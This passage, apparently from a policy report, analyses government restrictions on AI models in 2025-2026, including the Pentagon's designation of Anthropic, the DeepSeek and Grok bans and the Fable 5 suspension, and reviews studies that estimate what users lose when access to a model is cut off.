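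The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer described this label as typically reserved for firms from adversary countries. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without restrictions.

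Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

Civilian agencies reacted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the government's shared AI platform the day of the announcements, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within a week. The Pentagon, whose security was supposedly at stake, gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. This was a sensible way to avoid disruption, but it is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of sabotage. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three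 days after the announcements.

Ordinary customers kept access to Claude, but the order affected some of them indirectly. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. In a forecast made for a lawsuit, Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue during 2026 if the measures stayed in force.

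Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. One, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national-security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements and should have given it a hearing beforehand. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin as saying that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

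The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under this act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority read the act to cover the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

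The rulings are therefore compatible on the definitions but conflict on the government's motive and procedure. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The appeals court attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. It also held that the department could give notice afterwards, and that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since argued its case and lost.

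The technical question was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a copy already running on military systems, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use an old version indefinitely. Both points are true of every developer's models. The government had conceded before Lin that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

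Anthropic's case still differed because the company openly refused to permit two uses. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the act was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not at a contractor that honestly enforces its stated terms. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the department could choose not to buy Claude. The majority accepted that the secretary could make a "clean break" and avoid examining every contractor's use of Claude.

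The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

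### DeepSeek and Grok

Privacy regulators acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek soon after its chatbot became popular in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the service collected and where it was stored. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, a power it had also used against ChatGPT in 2023. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

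South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission instead recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek agreed. New downloads stopped on 15 February, but people who already had the app could keep using it. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company in China without their consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. The case shows that a government can avoid cutting off existing users even after a release, if it can tolerate the danger for a few weeks.

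Neither country stopped people from using DeepSeek's models, because the company had published the weights and other firms could host them. This hardly undermines a privacy regulator's aim, since a copy on an Italian server doesn't have to send anyone's data to China.

The Garante applied an EU-wide regulation that other authorities used differently. The Irish and French regulators asked DeepSeek questions without blocking it. Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but not until June. DeepSeek could have learned its obligations in advance from the regulation, but not which regulator would act or how quickly.

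Around the new year of 2026, users had Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produce sexualised images of real women and children. Unlike in the Fable 5 case, the harm had already happened when governments intervened. Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices on 3 and 8 January, and thought the company's answers relied too heavily on victims reporting the images themselves. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January.

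On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept to its written commitments. The blocks may have hastened X's decision, but nobody can separate their effect from that of other pressure. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had opened a formal investigation on 12 January without blocking Grok, and several other authorities were also pressing the company.

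### The reported request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that before the request, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all the laboratories agreed to the pause.

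The NSA has disputed reports that it is slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

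The case for a pause resembles the case for caution with model weights, because neither weights nor a method of breaking a code can be taken back once published. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work, according to VandeHei. But if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third group may well find them too, and a pause in a few American laboratories would not prevent that. Moving to the newer standards is the surer remedy, and the NSA had issued a public warning and guidance urging companies to do so.

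VandeHei makes the broader claim that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. The article names none of them and gives no source for the claim, which also conflicts with what the White House insisted in July, that companies need no permission. VandeHei considers the NSA's involvement smart and proactive. It may be, but developers can't prepare to meet a standard that is kept secret.

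### Published standards and ways out

The privacy and image cases relied on laws that existed before the incident. The designation of Anthropic also relied on statutory definitions, though judges disagree about what the broader definition means. The June order, the GPT-5.6 request and the reported cryptography request had no known published standard for the model or the research.

Having a standard did not make governments act more slowly or less severely. Italy acted under one of the most detailed privacy laws in the world, two days after first questioning the company. The law defined the company's duties but largely let the regulator choose the remedy and when to impose it. A published standard for dangerous AI capabilities could leave the same decisions to regulators.

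In five of the eight cases, access returned after the company made or promised changes: Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Grok in both countries and DeepSeek in South Korea. This does not show that all five were successful fixes, because both companies and governments have reason to describe a settlement as a safety improvement, and the public does not know what changed in the GPT-5.6 case.

Only the designation of Anthropic has produced a court ruling on whether the government acted lawfully, and the short length of the other restrictions probably explains much of this. Lin granted Anthropic a temporary injunction 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a federal court. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days and the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 13, so a lawsuit moving at that speed would have produced an order only after access had returned. An informal request is even harder to challenge, because there may be no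 decision for a judge to set aside. The lack of rulings against short restrictions is therefore not evidence that they were lawful.

### Incidents that brought no restriction

These eight cases attracted attention partly because governments acted abruptly, so they make abrupt action look more common than it is. Suppose 100 serious flaws are discovered and governments respond to 10 of them with sudden restrictions. If the press covers 90% of the restrictions and 10% of the other cases, readers will hear about nine of each, and sudden restrictions will seem to follow half of all serious flaws instead of a tenth.

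Governments have not restricted every model with a known problem. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale although, by Anthropic's account, both could reproduce the findings behind the June order. OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update in 2025 without a government order. Grok is perhaps the most useful comparison, because Britain and Indonesia faced the same flaw in the same week and only Indonesia blocked the service. The flaw alone cannot explain that difference, which may be due to the two countries' laws, politics and readiness to cut off a popular service.

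If VandeHei is right about the unreleased models, there is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the public record omits some restrictions. Including them would raise the count of government interventions but provide little evidence about sudden losses of access, since customers never had the models.

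## Natural experiments on losing access to a model

Fable 5's users had the model for three days, lost it for almost three weeks and then got it back. That sequence helps researchers estimate what the model was worth to users, which is usually hard because people choose the models they use. Early adopters may be more skilled than other people, and they may save the best model for their hardest work. A government order creates what economists call a natural experiment, because it takes the model from all users at once for reasons unrelated to how their work is going.

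Data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code, show that a simple comparison between models can mislead. A programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and the change becomes part of the project when somebody merges it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared pull requests that named Fable 5 with ones that named the older Claude Opus 4.8 on seven Wednesdays in July and August. Programmers merged 91.7% of the Opus 4.8 pull requests and 89.2% of the Fable 5 ones, which makes the older model look better. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same person in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

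### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose one group of programmers loses access to a model that another group never used. The table gives invented figures for the number of tasks each programmer finishes in a week.

| | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off | Change |
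|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who lose the model | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Programmers who never used it | 18 | 16 | −2 |

Losing the model reduced the first group's output by about one task a week. That group completed three fewer tasks a week than before, but the second group also completed two fewer, perhaps because of a public holiday, and the first group would probably have slowed down too. Subtracting one change from the other gives −3 − (−2) = −1. A manager who looked only at the first row would put the loss at three tasks a week, and one who looked only at the second column of numbers would conclude that losing the model helps, since 17 is more than 16.

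This answer assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost the model. If the first group had a longer holiday and would have finished three fewer tasks anyway, the true effect is zero and the estimate is off by one task. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe what would have happened without the cut-off, so they usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before it.

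### Fable 5's programmers during the suspension

Hua, a researcher at Harvard University, identified models from a credit line that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add to a programmer's work. The affected group consists of 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days. The comparison group consists of 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and never named Fable 5. Hua divided the period into four phases:

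| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Share naming Fable 5, among the affected group's pull requests with a Claude credit line | Share merged within seven days, among all the group's pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet on sale | 92.7% |
| First release | 9 to 12 June | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Suspension | 15 to 30 June | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| After the return | 2 to 15 July | 26.9% | 90.5% |

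Most of the group's work moved to Opus 4.8, which 74.6% of their credited pull requests named during the suspension. Hua then fitted this equation to the individual pull requests:

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε

Y is 1 if the pull request was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. Each developer has their own α, which accounts for their usual merge rate, and each calendar day has its own γ, which accounts for whatever changed for everybody that day. P₀, P₁ and P₃ equal 1 for the affected group's pull requests before the release, during the first release and after the return, respectively. The suspension is the baseline, so each β measures how far a phase differed from it. ε is the error term.

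Hua's main estimate is the average of β₁ and β₃, which cover the two phases with Fable 5. It came to 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The data are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from access, no benefit or slight harm.

β₀ serves as a check because it compares two phases in which nobody had Fable 5, so it should be close to zero. The estimate was −2.6, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, so the result does not refute the design, but the estimated difference is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

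The developers did not slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. A difference-in-differences comparison estimated that volume rose 8% after Fable 5 returned, with an interval from −2% to +20%. Hua considers this estimate unreliable because the comparison group's activity fell throughout the period for reasons related to how it was sampled.

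Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five other Claude model upgrades in 2026. The new models scored 5 to 18 percentage points higher than their predecessors on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, but the developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). This estimate is more precise than the one for the suspension, but the developers chose when to switch, so it lacks the main advantage of a natural experiment.

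Hua's explanation is that programmers mostly give AI models jobs that the older model can already do. Fable 5 solved 80.0% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%, but few people may give models the extra problems in their daily work. This is plausible, although merge rates are a poor test of it.

### What the merge rate misses

About 92% of the group's pull requests succeeded without Fable 5, and about 8% failed. A gain of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would therefore eliminate about half of the failures. Hua also estimated a change of 0.0 points in merging within one hour, which has more room to rise, but the interval extends almost six points either way.

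In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. It counts the same whether the author spent an afternoon repairing Opus 4.8's code before opening the pull request or accepted Fable 5's code at once. The steady number of pull requests is some evidence against large hidden delays, but people may have worked longer hours or chosen easier tasks.

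Three days was also too short for most people to change how they worked. They may have just been trying the model on whatever work they already had. They opened about twice as many pull requests a day during those three days as before, partly because the group included only people who were active then.

After access returned, the group used Fable 5 for a much smaller share of its work. On average, the share of pull requests naming Fable 5 was 54 points higher in the two phases with access than during the suspension. Hua divided the main estimate by that gap to estimate the effect on a pull request that used Fable 5. The result was about 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

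The low share in July is weak evidence that people had stopped wanting the model. Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic had released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June. A third of the group's credited pull requests in July named no model, and most of those came from one developer with a customised credit line. Of those that named a model, about 41% named Fable 5.

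The sample is also narrow. Hua could see only public projects, and only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. During the suspension, only 84 of the 253 active developers opened a pull request with a Claude credit line. To avoid depending on these lines, Hua repeated the analysis on all the pull requests these developers opened and found an effect of +0.5 points, with an interval from −2.3 to +3.3.

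Giving each developer equal weight in that larger sample raised the estimate to +3.6 points, with an interval from +0.1 to +7.1. This was the only version of the suspension estimate to reach statistical significance, and with so many versions, one could be significant by chance. But most of the other versions that limited the influence of very active developers also gave estimates between three and four points, so the benefit may have been larger for the typical programmer than for the average pull request.

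Finally, the method subtracts any harm that both groups suffered. If thousands of people moving to Opus 4.8 made it slower, the slowdown would have affected both groups and dropped out of the estimate. Hua's title is therefore a little too strong. The evidence makes a dramatic loss among these programmers unlikely, but it cannot rule out a modest one.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, had removed a more popular tool, ChatGPT, three years earlier. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI discovered a flaw that let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. On 30 March, the Garante ordered the company to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The regulator also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting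 large amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response, or it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT on 31 March. Pollicino and De Gregorio, in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, call Italy the first Western country to block the chatbot. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

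The Garante issued the order without warning and because of privacy concerns, not because of anything happening in the Italian economy. The order also applied only to Italy, so researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who kept access to the tool. Hua could not make this kind of comparison because Fable 5 disappeared everywhere.

### Did Italian programmers do less?

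Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after it. They counted new projects, saved changes to code and pull requests, and matched Italian users with similar ones abroad. Activity in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the comparison group. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 2% to 10%.

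This is an average over all Italian developers in the sample, including those who had never opened ChatGPT. If a third of them used it, for example, the average loss per user would be about 19%.

Activity returned to its earlier level once the ban ended. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% during the ban and was still 8.5% lower in the four weeks afterwards. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the ban caused lasting disruption to these users' work, but the 8.5% figure is only marginally significant and is compatible with a full recovery. More experienced users showed no significant fall.

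During the ban, developers adopted 8.4% fewer programming languages they had not used before, again a marginal result. Reviewing and discussing other people's code did not change significantly during the ban but rose 9.6% above its earlier level afterwards. Bonabi and colleagues count this rise as a benefit of access to ChatGPT, but Italians also had access before the ban, so access alone cannot explain the increase.

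Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban over a much shorter period, the four working days before and after it began, using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They found no significant change in overall output, though Italians closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. Less experienced Italian users became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of around 23%, and project owners accepted more of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they could not easily spot, but acknowledge that it may just have distracted these users.

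*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, reported a far more dramatic result, a fall in output of around 50% in the first two working days after the ban. The figure is for developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of output showed no significant fall, and the effect had gone by the third working day. The 2024 paper replaced this version, so the 50% figure is not a suitable estimate of the ban's effect.

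| Study | Period compared | Overall result | Newer developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Two working days on each side | About 50% fewer software releases among developers with a listed organisation | No significant fall in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Four working days on each side | No significant change in output | More output, and more of it accepted |
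| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | 6.4% less activity during the ban | 15.2% less activity during the ban |

The length of the period cannot fully explain why Kreitmeir and Raschky found no effect over four days of the ban. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to show the effect, but they estimate a significant fall of 7.9% for the first week alone, which includes those four days.

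The two teams also measured activity differently, with Bonabi and colleagues counting how much people did and Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recording whether they did anything on a given day. If a developer saved three changes in a day instead of six, only the first measure would fall. The teams also split beginners from experts differently, since Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced half includes accounts up to six years old. Nobody has reconciled the two results on beginners, so neither is a safe basis for policy.

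### Getting around a national ban

Some Italians could avoid the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. On the first working day after the order, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without the ban, on a Google index that runs from 0 to 100. The average increase over the week was about 21 points. Searching for a VPN does not prove that someone used one, so they also examined Tor, a network that hides where a user is. The number of Italians using Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while use of the ordinary entry points barely changed.

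If many people got around the ban, the studies understate the harm that losing ChatGPT would have done. Bonabi and colleagues tried to address this by analyzing the first week separately, because they expected few people to have adopted VPNs by then. But the search data suggest that many people started looking for VPNs on the first working day.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in every country in June, so users could not regain access with a VPN. In this respect, the suspension is a cleaner experiment than a national ban. The lack of a workaround is also why a worldwide withdrawal can hurt legitimate users more than a national ban of the same length, even though both take effect within a day.

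### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues used stock prices to estimate what investors thought of the Italian ban. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe, and treated information and professional services as the industries most exposed to ChatGPT. Exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value during the ban relative to the others. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly, so some companies may have gained from their competitors' losses.

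*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), an article from the university where Bertomeu works, suggested that the ban might be the best evidence yet of the technology's effect on business. But four weeks of lost work is too little to explain the 9%. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, four weeks' profit is about half a percent of its value, so even a company that earned nothing during the ban should have lost only that much.

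Bertomeu and colleagues found no clear recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors may have remained unsure about future privacy rules. If so, an abrupt restriction can do most of its financial damage by changing what people expect from the regulator. But the fall could also have outlasted the ban because these industries were doing badly in Italy for unrelated reasons.

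The evidence on analysts is stronger because it comes from comparing analysts who follow the same company. During the ban, analysts based in Italy became about 11 percentage points less likely to publish a forecast in a given month than analysts abroad. A later version of the paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found signs of less AI use among Italian analysts, and the effects were larger for those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. Forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell a share widened, which usually means that some traders know more than others. The later version's abstract does not mention company values.

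### Why the next-best option matters most

When a model is suspended, users lose the difference in value between that model and the best substitute, plus the trouble of switching. If the model is worth v₁ a week, the substitute is worth v₂ a week and switching is a one-time loss of s, users lose s + d(v₁ − v₂) over a suspension of d weeks. For example, if v₁ is 100, s is 5 and the suspension lasts three weeks, users lose 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 with a substitute worth 97, and 5 + 3 × 40 = 125 with a substitute worth 60.

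Programmers who used Fable 5 were close to the first case. They lost arguably the best model on sale, but Opus 4.8 came from the same company, worked in the same tool and could already do most of what they asked. Italian programmers in 2023 lost the leading general-purpose chatbot when few others existed.

Researchers disagree about how few alternatives Italians had when they lost access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither had reached Europe, and Bertomeu and colleagues agree that Bard arrived only in July 2023. Italians could certainly still pay for GitHub Copilot, which completed code as people typed. Bonabi and colleagues found that activity fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot supported and by 8.5% in projects in other languages. The smaller fall may mean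 that Copilot replaced some of what people had lost, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and Bonabi and colleagues treat the two figures as similar.

The two episodes are consistent with the argument about substitutes but don't prove it. Hua measured how often pull requests succeeded, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how active people were, and programmers relied on AI far more in 2026 than in early 2023. An order that removed every capable model in 2026 would probably have reduced activity by much more than 6.4%. Even an order covering only Anthropic's models, but all of them, would have tested the argument harder, because users would have had to switch suppliers.

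Good substitutes also strengthen the case for reviewing models before release, because users lose little from a delay when they already have a model that is nearly as good. In the earlier example of a two-week review, a substitute that cut both the model's weekly benefit and the weekly loss from a suspension to a fifth would lower the break-even harm from about 104 units to about 21.

### Short disruption and lasting loss

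The switching cost s comes early, while the weekly loss d(v₁ − v₂) accumulates for as long as the model is missing. Hua's results cover only the weekly loss. To avoid counting code written before the switch, Hua excluded the weekend after the suspension began and the day Fable 5 returned. People were discovering on those days that their tools had stopped working, so a brief but serious disruption would not appear in the results.

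The Italian studies cover the first working days but disagree about what happened. The 2023 version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study describes a two-day disruption as people looked for ways around the ban. Bonabi and colleagues found significant or marginally significant falls in the first and fourth weeks but not in the second and third, which doesn't look like either steady adaptation or a steadily growing loss.

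This evidence doesn't show how a permanent loss would affect users. Both restrictions ended within a month, and in Italy many people expected ChatGPT to return. People who expect a tool back soon may postpone difficult work instead of learning another way to do it, which would make a short ban look more harmful than it is. A longer ban would give people time to find substitutes, but missed learning could build up. The fall in new programming languages hints at this effect, but the data stop four weeks after the ban, so it is unknown whether developers caught up later.

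### People the studies leave out

These studies cover programmers who publish their code, listed companies and financial analysts. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) uses the Italian ban to study how many reviews consumers write. None of the studies covers insurance claims handlers or programmers whose employers keep their code private.

None covers cyber defenders either, although they may have had the most to lose. If Mythos 5 is as far ahead in cybersecurity as Anthropic says, the gap between it and the next-best option could be much wider for them than for someone fixing ordinary code. Merge rates also can't measure defenders' success, which consists of preventing attacks.

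Some American institutions regained Mythos 5 while other partners waited, so a researcher with access to security records might be able to compare how quickly the two groups repaired newly discovered flaws. The comparison would be imperfect because the government chose who regained access first and may have favoured organisations that were already better prepared.

Firms with automated production systems are also missing. A programmer who loses a model can pick another from a menu, but a system that sends thousands of requests overnight may fail until someone notices, switches it to another model and tests the results. Most of the damage could occur in the first few hours, and records of failed requests and delayed orders would show it better than pull requests do. Few firms can have depended on Fable 5 for such work by 12 June, but a government order against a model that had been available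 for a year would affect many more.

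## What customer reports and usage data show

Several software companies published short incident reports when Fable 5 was suspended. These reports cover the first hours of the suspension, which Hua's study of programmers leaves out.

### Failed requests over the first weekend

AWS posted its notice at 1:26 am on 13 June, according to IsDown, which rated the incident minor. If IsDown uses universal time, that was 9:26 pm on 12 June in Washington, about four hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return, but that Anthropic's other models still worked.

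GitLab, a code-hosting company, had already added Fable 5 to its chat assistant. According to its incident record, GitLab's *Duo* (2026), anyone who selected the model got an error message, and the failed requests kept error rates high in the services behind the assistant. Engineers fixed this by removing Fable 5 from the product. Users then had to choose another model themselves, so the assistant apparently had no automatic substitute. GitLab rated the incident severity 3, on a scale where 1 is the worst.

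Netlify, a web-hosting company that also runs a gateway, reported on the morning of 13 June that requests to Fable 5 were failing. It marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before anyone could use Fable 5 again. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of Netlify's incident record, gives the length as two days and one hour. Using such records to measure the suspension would badly underestimate its length, because companies close an incident when they have dealt with the errors, whether or not the model is back.

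When Fable 5 returned to Amazon Bedrock, it was available in a different set of regions. Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026), a test by a Japanese cloud consultancy, found the model working there on 1 July. AWS offered it in five regions, including Ireland and Tokyo, up from two on 10 June. Stockholm, one of the original two, was no longer listed, so some customers using that region may have had to change their settings.

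### Security teams and foreign staff

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official who now runs an advisory firm, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Gloster thought the suspension shortened the limited time they had to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI.

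Gloster did not name a company that had to abandon a project. Mythos 5 was also only three days old, so most of the work must have involved the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to selected organisations since April. Anthropic said the order affected none of its other models. If that included Mythos Preview, these teams lost an upgrade but kept the model they had been using. Organisations still waiting for access may have been worse off, because Anthropic had been expanding the programme when the order arrived.

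The order also worried employers with foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of employees who use AI. A security firm with engineers from a dozen countries might have to keep some of them off a project. Gloster warned that such restrictions could slow repairs and push people towards less visible workarounds.

Customers hardly had to carry out these duties during the suspension. Ordinary customers had no access left to control, and the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June could let their foreign employees use it.

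### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reported nearly 80 signatures, and SC Media later reported 126. The signatories included at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives, and some worked for Google, Adobe and Zoom.

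They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They wanted future rules to be based on scientific evidence, made through a democratic process, and no more restrictive than public safety requires.

Security professionals disagreed about the letter. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

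The letter's argument contains a tension. If Fable 5 was only slightly better than other models at finding flaws, as the letter suggests, defenders could switch to one of those models and lose little. If it was much better, defenders lost a lot, but the government also had more reason to worry about attackers getting past its safeguards. The signatories might reply that attackers could use only what the narrow bypass exposed, while defenders could use the whole model. This reply is weaker for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, because Fable 5's safeguards also blocked much legitimate security work.

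The signatures are good evidence that many security leaders objected to the order, but much weaker evidence that it caused harm. People could sign without having used either model, and no signatory is known to have published figures on repairs that the suspension delayed.

### Three days to become dependent

Two research firms that advise business buyers thought the immediate damage from the suspension was small. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) attributes this to the short time on sale. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the suspension's effect on Anthropic's market position, Forrester also judged the direct loss to be limited because companies had not yet built the model deeply into their systems.

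This view fits the incident records. Companies usually need weeks to test a new model before trusting it with important work, and those that had switched quickly could go back to Opus 4.8. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued the government, says it had built its platform on Fable 5, but unless it had early access, it had at most three days to do so.

The risk may be large even though the loss in June was small. Patience (2026) argued in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* that the order had turned dependence on one supplier from a theoretical risk into a concrete one. A firm that has used a model for months may already have dismissed the people who used to do the work, and the June suspension provides no evidence about how such a firm would cope.

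### Fallback models and contracts

Advisers soon told companies to prepare for another suspension. Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie told Bracy that companies should plan for AI models becoming unavailable, as they do for other interruptions. Gartner recommended ranking every affected process by importance and by how hard its mistakes are to reverse, then deciding which could safely use another model. It warned against accepting a supplier's default substitute, which may behave differently, and it thought some work should go back to people.

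Gartner also told companies to check their contracts, most of which did not anticipate a government suspension. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a supplier when events outside its control prevent delivery. These events typically include government orders, so customers may have no claim for their losses. Customers could instead negotiate a right to leave the contract, a refund for the lost period or a guaranteed substitute.

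There is little evidence that companies followed this advice. No company is known to have published a changed contract or the results of a fallback test run because of the suspension. In July, Zheng told Vercel's customers to set up fallback models, but this was to keep requests running when Fable 5's new classifiers blocked them. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that switching between models is becoming a standard feature of business software, and attributes this to companies looking for cheaper models. More use of gateways is therefore not a sign that companies are preparing for government orders.

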